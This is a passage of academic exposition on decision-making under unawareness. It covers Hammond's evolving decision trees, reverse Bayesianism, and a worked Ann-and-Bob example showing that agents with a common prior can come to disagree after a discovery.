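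Hammond denies that even the analyst has a complete list of possibilities. Karni and Vierø's later work on people who expect discoveries still uses one large space of conceivable states. Hammond instead lets a decision tree, the diagram of a person's choices and their possible results, grow in ways that no model describes in advance. Like a chess program, the decision-maker looks ahead only so far and then estimates how good each position is. After each decision they drop the branches no longer relevant, add whatever they have since thought of, and decide again. This is sensible advice, but it makes their choices harder for an analyst to predict, because the estimates are subjective and the additions are unknown.

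Most of this work concerns one person at a time, but Aumann's theorem concerns at least two. Suppose Ann and Bob share Columbus's original probabilities and have no private information. They hear of the possible continent together, and both follow reverse Bayesianism exactly. The rule lets each of them choose how much probability to give the continent. If Ann gives it 0.4 and Bob gives it 0.1, her probability for reaching India is 0.30 and his is 0.45. They still agree on how likely India is if there is no continent. Once they tell each other their probabilities for India, the difference is common knowledge, and neither has a reason to change. So people who start with a common prior can lose it after a discovery, even if they make no mistakes. This supports Devereaux and Koppl's conclusion about agreeing to disagree better than their own argument does.
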